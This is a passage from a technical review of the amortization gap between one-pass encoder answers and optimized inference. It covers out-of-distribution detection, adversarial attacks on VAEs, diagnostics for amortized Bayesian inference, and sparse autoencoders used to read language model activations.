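Two more recent detectors do not use the gap. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) ran images through a pretrained encoder and used a diffusion model to compute the likelihood of the resulting features. Likelihood then performed on par with the best detectors, which suggests that much of the original trouble came from working with pixels. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) used a continuous normalizing flow, which turns each image into a noise vector by an invertible transformation. Unfamiliar images produce vectors that are highly atypical in ways the likelihood misses, so the detector tests whether each vector looks like a draw from the noise distribution. This works on single images and gives strict control over the rate of false alarms.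 A flow computes the noise vector exactly, up to numerical error, so it has no amortization gap to measure. The method's success therefore shows that a generative model can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs even when its inference is exact.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) adds stronger perturbations to inputs that are less similar to a stored bank of familiar examples. This lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar inputs relative to familiar ones without retraining the flow. The correction worked even when the flow received only noise in place of the image, so in that case the comparison with the stored examples must have provided the information about unfamiliarity.

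Some scores called "regret" measure something else. In *DynaSubVAE* (2025), the term refers to how much a prediction loss would change if the model assigned an input to a different subgroup. Calculating this does not involve optimizing the hidden code, so the score does not estimate the amortization gap.

### Adversarially altered images

An attacker can also alter a familiar image slightly so that the encoder encodes it incorrectly. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) describes early attacks of this kind on VAEs and related models. In one, an optimizer changes the pixels until the encoder's output resembles its output for another image, and the decoder then produces that other image. This attack needed smaller changes on average than one on the VAE's whole training objective.

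In theory, such attacks should produce a large gap. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) prove in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* that, if the log posterior is smooth enough in x, the KL divergence between the exact posteriors for the original and altered images shrinks faster than the size of the alteration. A small enough alteration therefore barely moves the posterior, so if it moves the encoder's output a long way, that output must now be far from the posterior. The proof covers only vanishingly small alterations, so the prediction has to be tested on real attacks.

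Kuzina and colleagues used this idea to repair the model's answers. They took 50 test images from each dataset and made ten altered versions of each, choosing the alterations to change the encoder's output as much as possible. They then started a Markov chain at the encoder's output for the altered image and ran it towards the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses gradients to choose its moves. They measured the structural similarity between the model's reconstructions of the original and altered images, where 1 means identical. On MNIST, where the chain ran for 500 steps, similarity rose from 0.70 to 0.88 for alterations of up to 0.1 per pixel, and from 0.36 to 0.76 for alterations of up to 0.2. The effect was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where similarity rose from 0.59 to 0.66 for alterations of up to 0.1.

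The optimized belief helped a classifier less. Kuzina and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the encoder's means and then attacked it. On MNIST at the lower limit, the chain raised the share of predictions that survived the attack from 8% to 25%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered digits from 90% to 76%, probably because the classifier was trained on means and now received samples from the chain. Replacing a fast answer with a better approximation to the posterior can therefore reduce the accuracy of a later component trained on the fast answers.

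None of this shows that the gap detects an attack. In a test on 500 altered digits, Kuzina and colleagues found that the chain moved codes towards higher posterior probability, a statistically significant shift (p = 0.029). But their measure evaluates the codes before and after refinement against the original image, which a deployed detector would not have. A detector would have to compare the two codes using only the altered image, and the improvement would have to be larger than for unaltered images. The chain improves unaltered images too, cutting the reconstruction error on ordinary MNIST digits from 579 to 478. The detection rate would depend on how far the two ranges of improvement overlap, but the study measured only repair.

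Its test of an attacker who knows about the chain is still encouraging for detection. Such an attacker has to move both the encoder's output and the refined code. Small alterations failed to do this, and the reconstructions stayed about as similar to each other as the images were. With much larger alterations, the attack visibly turned a 4 into a 0 or a 9. The posterior should change in that case because the image shows a different digit, so a detector based on the gap could reasonably not flag it. However, Kuzina and colleagues used only one attack method, and they note that stronger adaptive methods exist.

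Computation time is another obstacle. Running 500 steps took about 0.05 seconds per digit, compared with 0.0001 seconds for the encoder alone. With a large hierarchical VAE trained on faces, it took more than 31 seconds per image. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) avoids this delay by using the reconstruction error and the code's distance from those of normal inputs, both of which come from a single pass. These measures detect poor reconstructions and unusual codes, but they don't show whether a better code was available.

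### Why similar inputs are harder to detect

Regret can flag an unfamiliar input only if the encoder handles it badly. An encoder trained on clothing has not been trained on the thin strokes of digits, so it outputs a code that a few steps of optimization can improve considerably. Xiao and colleagues attribute the weak results on faces and scenes to their textures, which are much the same as those in the training photographs once the images are shrunk to CIFAR-10 size. The encoder can describe those textures well even if it was never trained on a face. Likewise, in the Gaussian example, an encoder that had learned the right rule had no gap even at very rare readings.

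Cremer and colleagues found large gaps even on the CIFAR images their encoder was trained on. If the gap varies widely among familiar photographs, a modest increase for faces will not distinguish them from those photographs.

Yamaguti (2026), in *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps*, found a similar contrast between mild and severe changes in a different inference problem. Yamaguti trained a network to take an image of a fractal and predict the geometric rules that generate it, then refined each prediction by gradient descent. Refinement worked better from the network's predictions than from random starting points. This advantage survived reflections and changes in how the fractal was drawn, but it weakened for fractals with new kinds of structure. Yamaguti also trained a version of the network only to reproduce the picture. Its one-pass answers reproduced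 the pictures better, but refinement got stuck, barely improving them and ending at worse solutions. Because the improvement was so small, those answers would have seemed trustworthy under a score like regret.

A model can also handle an unfamiliar input well. Before any optimization, the CIFAR-10 VAE already reconstructed images of house numbers well, and Xiao and colleagues saw no obvious change in the reconstructions afterwards. High regret correctly identified these images as unfamiliar, but the model handled them competently by the ordinary standard for an autoencoder. The detection tests label each image by the dataset it came from, so a high AUROC does not show whether the model's inferences about the flagged images were any less accurate.

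## Does the gap reveal wrong answers in scientific data analysis?

Researchers can test accuracy more directly in scientific data analysis than in image detection. The scientist specifies the model instead of training it, so the model stays fixed, and a slow but dependable sampler can often compute its posterior. Researchers can then compare a network's fast answer with that posterior for each dataset.

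### Learning a posterior from simulations

In amortized Bayesian inference, the model is usually a simulator with unknown parameters θ, such as the infection rate in a model of an epidemic. Training repeats three steps many thousands of times:

1. Draw θ from the prior p(θ).
2. Run the simulator with that θ to produce an artificial dataset y.
3. Adjust the network q(θ|y) to give more probability to the θ that produced y.

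With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, q(θ|y) approaches the posterior. The training objective is, up to a constant, the average KL divergence from the posterior to q, which is the opposite direction from a VAE's. This objective heavily penalizes a network that gives almost no probability to plausible values, so an undertrained network tends to spread its probability too widely.

The trained network then takes real data and returns a posterior almost at once. In *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026), a network took about 12 hours to train but then only 4 seconds per analysis, compared with 35 minutes for Stan, a standard MCMC program. The two posteriors agreed well except on two parameters, which the network slightly underestimated. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) gives gravitational waves from merging black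 holes as an example of where speed can matter, since an immediate answer could let astronomers set up instruments to catch other signals from the same event.

The term "amortization gap" has carried over to this field, and *OneFlowSBI* (2026) uses it in the same sense.

### When the simulator leaves something out

A simulation gap is a difference between the simulator and the process that produces the real data. It is an error in the model, but it can also cause inference errors, because the real data may be unlike anything in the network's training. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow 2*, point out that MCMC does not have these inference errors. If the sampler converges, it returns the posterior of the assumed model, however badly that model describes reality. A network's output can differ from that posterior and not be a valid inference from any model.

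Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, measured this drift with a model of reaction times. The model treats a choice between two options as a random walk in which evidence accumulates noisily until it reaches a threshold and the person responds. Its five parameters are a rate of accumulation and a threshold for each of two experimental conditions, plus the time spent on everything other than deciding.

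Schmitt and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from this model and 100 from each of three contaminated versions, in which 10% of the responses were fast guesses, slow responses due to mind wandering, or a mixture. Neither the network nor Stan allowed for contamination. For each dataset, the researchers compared 4,000 draws from the network with 4,000 from Stan, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples that is near zero when both come from the same distribution.

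| Reaction times | Distance between network and MCMC posteriors (median, 95% interval) | Distance of the data from the training simulations |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 (0.13–0.56) | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 (0.23–1.01) | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 (0.83–3.18) | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 (1.44–3.40) | 2.68 |

The network and MCMC nearly matched when the simulator was right and disagreed more when it was wrong. This is evidence for the stronger claim that the gap can predict errors in the optimized belief as well as in the fast answer. The contamination made the model wrong, so even the MCMC posterior was no longer a sound inference about the person. The disagreement rose without anyone supplying the true parameters.

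The disagreement is a better warning of fast guesses than of slow responses. Fast guesses raised the median disagreement tenfold, and the interval lies entirely above the one for clean data. Slow responses only doubled the median, and the intervals overlap, so a threshold on the disagreement would miss many of those datasets or flag many clean ones. One plausible reason is that the model allows no response faster than the non-decision time, so a few very fast guesses force the exact posterior towards values that rarely occurred with such data in the network's training.

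The last column comes from the detector that Schmitt and colleagues proposed. A summary network compresses each dataset into a few numbers, and training pushes these numbers towards a standard Gaussian. The detector measures how far the summaries of real data fall from those of simulated data. This distance measures how unfamiliar the data are, without using the posterior. In this experiment, it ranked the four conditions in the same order as the disagreement with MCMC did.

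The ranking did not hold in the experiment on handwritten digits, where unfamiliarity helped detect that something had changed but was a poor guide to the size of the error. The network inferred the style of a digit after training only on 0 to 4. Of the unseen digits, 9 looked the least familiar, with a distance of 5.70, yet the network's error on it was the smallest, at 0.75. When the network also received the digit's label, extreme styles of familiar digits had a distance of only 0.17 but an error of 0.90, larger than the error on 9.

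### Checking each dataset in turn

Running MCMC on every dataset would make the network unnecessary. In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) use checks that take less computation to decide which datasets need MCMC.

Before any real data arrive, analysts test the network on simulated datasets with known parameters. If the network is well calibrated, the true value is equally likely to take any rank among the network's draws. A network that ignored the data and always returned the prior could pass this test, so analysts also check that its estimates follow the true values. Both tests measure average performance on simulated data, so they can't show whether the answer for a particular real dataset is sound. Three further steps address that.

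**Step one: distance.** The method reduces the dataset to summary statistics s and computes their Mahalanobis distance from the training simulations,

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training summaries. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the simulations vary little. If D is within the range of the nearest 95% of training simulations, the method accepts the network's answer. Otherwise the dataset goes to step two.

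**Step two: importance weights.** The network draws 2,000 values of θ, and each draw receives a weight,

w = p(y|θ) p(θ) / q(θ|y).

If q is the exact posterior, Bayes' rule makes every importance weight w equal to p(y), so unequal weights mean that the network's posterior differs from the model's. Of the two checks that come before MCMC, only this one measures that difference, as likelihood regret does for images. The importance-weighted bound averages the same weights, so the log of the average weight minus the average log weight estimates the inference gap without any optimization.

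A large gap can concentrate the weight on a few draws, as it does for the clipped encoder from the earlier worked example. At a reading of 6, the encoder's gap is 4 nats. Half of the posterior probability lies above 3, the exact posterior mean, but only about five of 2,000 draws from the encoder's distribution would land there. Those five draws would have to carry about half of the total weight, so any estimate based on them would be very unstable.

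The method detects this instability with Pareto k-hat, a diagnostic from *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015). The diagnostic fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard description of extreme values, to the largest weights (134 for 2,000 draws). The fitted shape parameter, k-hat, describes how heavy the tail is. The weights have a finite variance when k-hat is below 0.5, an infinite variance but a finite mean when it is between 0.5 and 1, and no finite mean when it is above 1. Vehtari and colleagues chose 0.7 as the practical limit because, in their simulations, estimates above it converged too slowly to be useful and had unreliable error estimates.

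If k-hat is at most 0.7, the method replaces the largest weights with smoother values from the fitted distribution and resamples the draws in proportion to their weights. Passing this test therefore means that the network's answer was close enough for reweighting to correct it, though it may have been inaccurate beforehand. K-hat also depends on more than the gap. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) notes that it tends to rise with the number of parameters and that a high value doesn't always mean the approximation is useless.

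The third step runs MCMC on the remaining datasets, using 2,048 parallel chains that start from the network's draws. The method accepts the result if the chains agree closely with one another.

### How many answers needed correcting

Li, Vehtari and colleagues tried the workflow on four problems. Two used real data, from mice judging visual stimuli and from people taking an online test of implicit associations. The other two used simulated data, one from the same prior as the training data and the other from a prior twice as wide.

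| Problem | Datasets | Accepted at step one | Accepted at step two | Accepted at step three | Unresolved | Approximate speed-up over MCMC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values (simulated, wider prior) | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 5× |
| Binary outcomes (simulated, same prior) | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 120× |
| Mouse perception (real) | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 60× |
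| Human decisions (real) | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 15× |

The binary-outcome problem shows how often the method raises false alarms, because all of its datasets came from the training distribution. Step one sent 481 of the 10,000 datasets (4.8%) on to the next step, close to the 5% that the threshold implies. The network's original answers for these 481 were mostly good.

Even datasets that really were unusual often did not have a large gap. Step two could correct 93% of the flagged mouse datasets and 75% of the flagged extreme-value datasets. It did worse on the human decision datasets, where 675 of the 1,502 flagged (45%) failed the k-hat test. Those 675 took up 526 of the workflow's 659 minutes. The chains also failed to converge for 121 of them, so the workflow supplied no reliable reference for those.

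The workflow computes weights only for flagged datasets, so the table doesn't show how many of the 13,498 decisions datasets accepted at step one would have failed at step two. Li, Vehtari and colleagues compared samples of the accepted answers with careful MCMC runs. Most were good, but some were poor even for datasets close to the training simulations. They found that distance from the simulations correlated positively with error in the three problems with unfamiliar data and negatively for the binary outcomes. They recommend sending every dataset to step two when accuracy matters most. Step two took about 1.9 seconds per decisions dataset, so checking all 15,000 would take roughly eight hours, compared with an estimated 193 hours for MCMC. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) suggests comparing the network with a slower sampler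 on only a small subset.

All of these comparisons use the model's posterior as the standard, so the workflow corrects only the first of the two parts of error. If the random-walk model misdescribes how people take the online test, step three still returns the correct posterior under that model, and the result passes the workflow's checks.

### What the weights can miss

The weights are computed only at values of θ that the network proposes. Suppose a posterior has two separate, equally probable peaks, and the network reproduces one perfectly but gives the other no probability. At every draw, the posterior density is exactly half the network's density q, so every weight equals p(y)/2. The weights are as even as they would be for a perfect answer, so k-hat does not detect the missing half of the probability. The average weight is half what it should be, but noticing this would require an independent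 value of p(y), which nobody has. Even the exact inference gap is only log 2, or about 0.69 nat.

The training objective makes this failure less likely, because it penalizes a network for leaving out plausible values. But Li, Vehtari and colleagues warn that the training loss alone doesn't show whether the network covers every peak. MCMC may also miss a peak that the network missed, because its chains start from the network's draws and may be unable to cross to it. Starting some chains elsewhere helps guard against this, as it does with optimization.

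Computing a weight also requires the likelihood p(y|θ). Many simulators can generate data but can't compute this likelihood, because doing so requires summing over every random path the program could have taken. For those models, step two is impossible unless a second network learns the likelihood, and then the check depends on that network too.

A slow procedure can also share the network's errors. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) builds an MCMC sampler whose updates come from trained networks. Like any sampler, it must run again for each dataset, but running longer chains does not remove the networks' errors. Comparing its early and late output would therefore do little to detect them. The slow answer is a good reference only when it is computed from the model's own probabilities.

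### Training on the disagreement

Because the weights require no true parameters, they can also serve as a training signal. Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, add a self-consistency loss to the usual objective:

Var[log p(y|θ) + log p(θ) − log q(θ|y)].

This loss is the variance of log w over several values of θ, usually drawn from the network. It is zero when the weights w are equal. For the clipped encoder at a reading of 6, it is 8, which is twice the gap in nats. The network's draws are very poor early in training, so Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues recommend setting the loss's coefficient to zero at first and increasing it later.

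Earlier work used the self-consistency loss on simulated data to get more out of a small number of simulations. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, apply it to real data, where the true parameters are unknown. They prove that when the likelihood is known and the loss covers all the parameter values the posterior allows, only the exact posterior minimizes the loss. Adding it therefore doesn't change the posterior that the network is trained to approximate.

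In a test with ten unknown means, Mishra and colleagues trained a network on 1,024 labelled simulations centred on zero. For observations centred on 2 or more, the ordinary network's posterior was wrong and had almost zero width, indicating almost no uncertainty. Adding the self-consistency loss on 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 kept the posterior accurate, even for observations centred beyond 3. As few as four unlabelled observations gave a clear improvement.

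Another experiment modelled yearly air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. The ordinary network was highly inaccurate for many countries. When trained with the extra loss on data from eight of the countries, the network closely matched Stan's results for all but one of the 15.

The method is weaker when a network must also learn the likelihood. Mishra and colleagues describe an extreme case where one network always returns the prior and the other assigns every dataset the same likelihood whatever the parameters. The networks are perfectly consistent with each other, but both can be badly wrong. Ruling this out requires the ordinary simulation loss, and even with it, errors were larger than with a known likelihood, especially in the posterior's width.

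Self-consistency training improves the network's fast answer, but it can also remove a warning about the model by shrinking the gap. If researchers applied it to the contaminated reaction times, the network would learn to match the MCMC posterior on those data, and the disagreement that had revealed the fast guesses would shrink. The model would still not account for guessing, so its conclusions about the person would still be wrong despite the smaller gap.

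Correcting the model's error requires changing what the network is trained to approximate. In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) replace the usual likelihood with a loss that limits the influence of outliers, such as readings from a faulty instrument. Their method still needs no MCMC for new data. On contaminated data, its answer should differ from the standard posterior by design, so comparing it with ordinary MCMC could show a large gap when the fast answer is better.

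## Does the gap distort the tools used to read a model's activations?

In the scientific examples, researchers specified the model in advance, so only the inference needed checking. Interpretability researchers have to learn a model and do inference in it at the same time. They want to know which concepts a language model is representing at a given point in a text, and their data are its activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, each list has 768 entries.

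Researchers usually assume that each concept, or feature, has its own direction in activation space. An activation is then roughly the sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap a little, which is called superposition.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the feature directions and estimates their strengths. Its encoder computes the strengths in one pass, s = σ(Wx + b), where x is the activation and σ sets low scores to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as Ds, where the columns of the dictionary D are the feature directions. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together so that a few active features rebuild each activation accurately.

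Sparse coding, an older method from vision research, uses the same kind of dictionary but has no encoder. For each activation, it solves

min over s of ‖x − Ds‖² + λ‖s‖₁,

where ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths and λ sets how heavily to penalize them. A common algorithm for this, FISTA, repeatedly adjusts the strengths to reduce the reconstruction error and then shrinks them all towards zero. Inference-time optimization is a hybrid that keeps a trained SAE's dictionary but replaces its encoder with a procedure of this kind.

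The encoder's code s is the fast answer. The optimized belief, here a single best code rather than a distribution, is the code that minimizes the objective. The amortization gap is the difference between the two codes.

### Why a single layer falls short

Suppose two feature directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.6. An activation containing only the first feature, at strength 1, has a dot product of 1 with the first direction and 0.6 with the second. An encoder that scores each feature by its dot product needs a threshold above 0.6 to keep the second feature off, but that threshold would also miss the second feature when it is present alone at strength 0.5. Sparse coding avoids this problem by fitting the features jointly. Once the first feature accounts for the whole activation, the second stays at zero, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

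With two features in two dimensions, an encoder could learn weights that cancel the overlap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that it can't do this for every feature when features outnumber dimensions. They consider N features, of which up to K can be active at once (K ≥ 2), in an activation with M < N dimensions. They assume that M is still large enough for an ideal method to recover every code. The proof shows that a single linear layer followed by a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, cannot do so:

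1. Suppose the encoder recovers every code. When only feature i is active, its score before the ReLU must equal its strength, and all other scores must be zero or negative.
2. Now activate features i and j together. The scores before the ReLU are linear, so feature i's score is its own strength plus whatever feature j adds to it. The total must still equal feature i's strength, so feature j must add exactly zero.
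3. The same argument applies to every pair, so each feature affects only its own score. The scores therefore span N dimensions.
4. But the encoder computes the scores linearly from an activation with M dimensions, so they can span at most M. Since M is less than N, this is a contradiction.

The theorem rules out exact recovery of every possible code, but it doesn't establish how large the errors are. An encoder could still be nearly right on most activations. The argument also doesn't apply to encoders with more layers.

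*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for noisy activations whose features are either on or off. If a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single weighted sum of the activation's entries can give the exact probability that the feature is on. The entries that count as evidence change from one activation to the next, but the weights in the sum are fixed. The result covers most common SAE designs, but not TopK SAEs. These keep only the k highest-scoring features, so whether one feature is active depends on the scores of the others.

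### Measuring the gap with known features

O'Neill and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data with N = 16, M = 8 and K = 3. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each true feature to a learned one and averages the correlations between their strengths, so a perfect method scores 1.

When trained directly on the true codes, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has an extra hidden layer, scored about 0.1 higher than the single-layer encoder. When the methods had the true dictionary instead, the MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and inference-time optimization scored highest. The MLP's advantage on known codes grew slightly in a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

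The ranking changed when the methods also had to learn the dictionary, as they must with a real language model. Inference-time optimization on the SAE's dictionary then did about as well as the SAE's encoder. Sparse coding, which used iterative inference while learning its dictionary, scored more than 10% higher than either. Kim and colleagues had similarly found that refining the inference after training gave little benefit in their text VAE.

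O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 features. To test whether the features were interpretable, they gave GPT-4o examples of text that activated a feature and asked it to describe the feature. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the description to predict which new examples would activate the feature. They scored these predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

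| Method | Reconstruction error (normalized) | Average active features | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a single-layer encoder | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Autoencoder with an MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The GPT-2 results favour a better one-pass encoder over iterative inference. O'Neill and colleagues say sparse coding probably did worse because they had not optimized its training. The comparison also doesn't isolate the amortization gap, because each method learned its own dictionary. F1 measures how well a description predicts when a feature activates, so it doesn't establish that the feature was truly present in any particular activation.

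### New combinations of familiar features

An encoder might work well on the combinations of features in its training data and fail on others. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial data. Whenever the first feature was active, the other active features came from one half of the feature list in the training data and from the other half in the test data.

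Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, predicts that recovery becomes possible once the number of dimensions M exceeds a constant times K ln(N/K), where N is the number of features and K is the number active at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a constant of about 2 in their experiments. With 100 features and 10 active, the threshold is 47 dimensions. With a million features and 100 active, it would be about 1,800, well below the 4,096 dimensions of a typical large language model.

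Above this threshold, FISTA with the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly. A simple classifier trained on these codes could tell whether the first feature's strength exceeded 0.5 with about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. The SAEs levelled off at an MCC between 0.2 and 0.5, even with many more dimensions than the threshold requires, and more training data didn't bring them up to FISTA's level.

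A small example with three features in two dimensions shows one way an encoder can fail. The training data paired feature 2 with feature 1 and with feature 3, but never paired 1 with 3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the encoder an extra hidden layer of 256 units, and it recovered the familiar pairs almost perfectly. But it assigned activations containing features 1 and 3 to the pairs it had been trained on. As with the larger VAE encoders that overfitted, extra capacity helped only on inputs like the training data. If the dictionary is right, optimizing the code for the new activation should recover the correct pair, and the large gap would be a useful warning.

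### When the dictionary is wrong

The main comparison gave FISTA the true dictionary, while the SAEs had to learn theirs, so it doesn't show whether the SAEs' encoders or their dictionaries were at fault. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two by running FISTA on the dictionaries the SAEs had learned. The table gives approximate scores with 10 active features and 5,000 training samples.

| Dictionary | Inference | MCC |
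|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | at least 0.95 |
| Learned using FISTA | FISTA | 0.75–0.95, falling to about 0.3 with 10,000 features |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15–0.4 |

Replacing the encoder made little difference, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. Many of its directions were wrong. With 5,000 features, a TopK SAE activated about the right number of features, but only 3% of those features were correct. Tuning λ raised the MCC of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the score with the true dictionary. TopK SAEs did much better with only 100 features. Their dictionaries were close to the true one and gave an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations.

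The gap is a less reliable warning when the dictionary is wrong, because the optimized code is then wrong too, and the encoder can match it closely while still misreading the activation. This is the second part of the error described at the start, the difference between the optimized belief and the truth.

A poor encoder may still be partly responsible for a poor dictionary, because training fits the dictionary's directions to the encoder's codes. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues therefore removed the encoder from training as well. Their model updates its features over several steps, and at each step features with overlapping directions suppress one another. Its dictionary learning rule also compensates for the rarity of some features, so it doesn't learn them much more slowly than common ones.

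Vafaii and colleagues tested the encoder-free model on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. They used RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether researchers can change one attribute of something a language model represents while leaving its other attributes alone. With 524,288 features, the encoder-free model scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for the best SAE trained on the same amount of data. But another iterative model, which used a conventional rule to learn its dictionary, scored only 0.685, so iterative inference alone doesn't explain the improvement. Vafaii and colleagues describe earlier results with iterative inference on language models as mixed.

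Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a smaller benefit on Gemma-2-2B. They trained classifiers for eight text-classification tasks, which averaged 95.8% accuracy on codes from FISTA with its own dictionary, 94.6% on codes from a TopK SAE and 95.6% on the raw activations. They note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so the evidence that SAEs fail on new combinations comes from artificial data.

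### When the objective is wrong

A mistaken assumption in the objective can also affect both the encoder and the optimizer. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) interprets SAE training as a search for the most probable codes under a prior. Because the sparsity penalty applies to each activation separately, that prior treats neighbouring activations as independent. In an image, each activation corresponds to a small patch, and one object usually covers several patches, but shuffling the patches would leave the training objective unchanged. An SAE can therefore split one object among several features without an added penalty.

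Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into a smooth part, which should resemble that of neighbouring patches, and a local part for details such as edges. Its encoder estimates the smooth part from those neighbours. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, Spatial-SAE improved every measure of interpretability for all four types of SAE they tested. For TopK SAEs, one measure of how well features matched labelled objects rose from 57.5 to 65.4. Reconstruction usually got worse, mostly in fine spatial detail.

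Spatial-SAE encodes in one pass, so these gains did not require iterative inference. Some of the improvement comes from the new encoder, which uses information from other patches. But when Mencattini and colleagues compared the same encoder with and without the spatial prior on artificial data, the prior raised the F1 score for identifying active features by up to 6.9 percentage points. The assumption of independence was therefore a separate source of error.

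Optimizing the usual objective separately for each activation would not correct this error, because the objective makes the same assumption. Mencattini and colleagues cite an argument that the independence prior also harms SAEs for language models, whose activations depend on the order of the text. Their own experiments cover only vision and artificial data, so they don't show how much this matters for language.

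### Flagging an unreliable reading

A researcher could check one reading by optimizing the code for that activation with the dictionary fixed, then comparing the result with the encoder's code. This is easier than with a VAE because the sparse-coding objective is convex, so it has no inferior local optima. In the tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, FISTA reached the same solution after 100 steps whether it started from zero or from the encoder's code.

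But the penalty can create a gap even when the encoder's output is correct. Suppose a single feature with a direction of length 1 is active at strength 2, and λ is 0.5. For an estimated strength s, the objective is (2 − s)² + 0.5s, which is lowest at s = 1.75. An encoder that outputs the true strength of 2 therefore has a small gap, while one that outputs 1.75 has none.

TopK SAEs limit the number of active features instead of using λ. Finding the best k features in a large dictionary is too hard to do exactly, so researchers often use a greedy algorithm called matching pursuit. *Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs* explains that the algorithm selects the feature that best matches what remains of the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds this procedure into an encoder to handle correlated features, which shallow encoders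 tend to miss.

Matching pursuit is not always a good reference either. In the earlier example of two directions with a dot product of 0.6, suppose the features are active at strengths 1 and 0.5. The algorithm assigns the first feature a strength of 1.3, because its direction overlaps with the second, and then assigns the second feature only 0.32. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by recalculating all the strengths after each selection.

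*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses orthogonal matching pursuit to measure the gap in SAEs with a simplified structure. The features chosen by the encoder and the algorithm overlapped by about 82% on average, and recalculating the features' strengths reduced the relative reconstruction error by 0.024. The study uses these averages to assess the encoder as a whole, and doesn't show which method was right when the two disagreed or whether disagreement on one activation predicts a mistake.

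The extra computation could also be a problem. In the same study, orthogonal matching pursuit processed activations about 11,000 times more slowly than the encoder of a standard dense SAE. Per-input methods can still work with very large language models. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applies matching pursuit to Llama-3.1 405B, using a dictionary of stored activations. ITDA trained on a single consumer GPU, though its reconstructions are generally worse than those of SAEs.

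A more direct test of individual readings uses a one-pass score instead of the gap. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether features in TopK SAEs stayed active when a text was paraphrased. For each active feature, they measured how far its score was above the cutoff for selection. This margin predicted which features would become inactive, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.85 across seven layers of GPT-2. At layer 8, 94.1% of the features closest to the cutoff became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

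When Huang and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Stability is an imperfect test of correctness, because some features represent the wording that a paraphrase changes. Even so, the margin requires almost no extra computation, so a check based on the gap would be worth running only if it did better than the margin.

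Another approach is to certify an SAE as a whole. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) replaces a language model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and uses the resulting predictions to derive an upper bound on the original model's average loss. For three language models, the bound was lower than the loss from assigning every word equal probability, which is a weak standard. The certificate also doesn't cover individual features. An SAE could preserve the model's predictions while dividing the activation into the wrong features.

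Researchers could test the gap directly on artificial data with known features by computing it for each activation and checking whether it is larger when the encoder has selected the wrong features. They would need to use the SAE's learned dictionary, because the true dictionary would make the optimized code a much better reference than it would be in practice.

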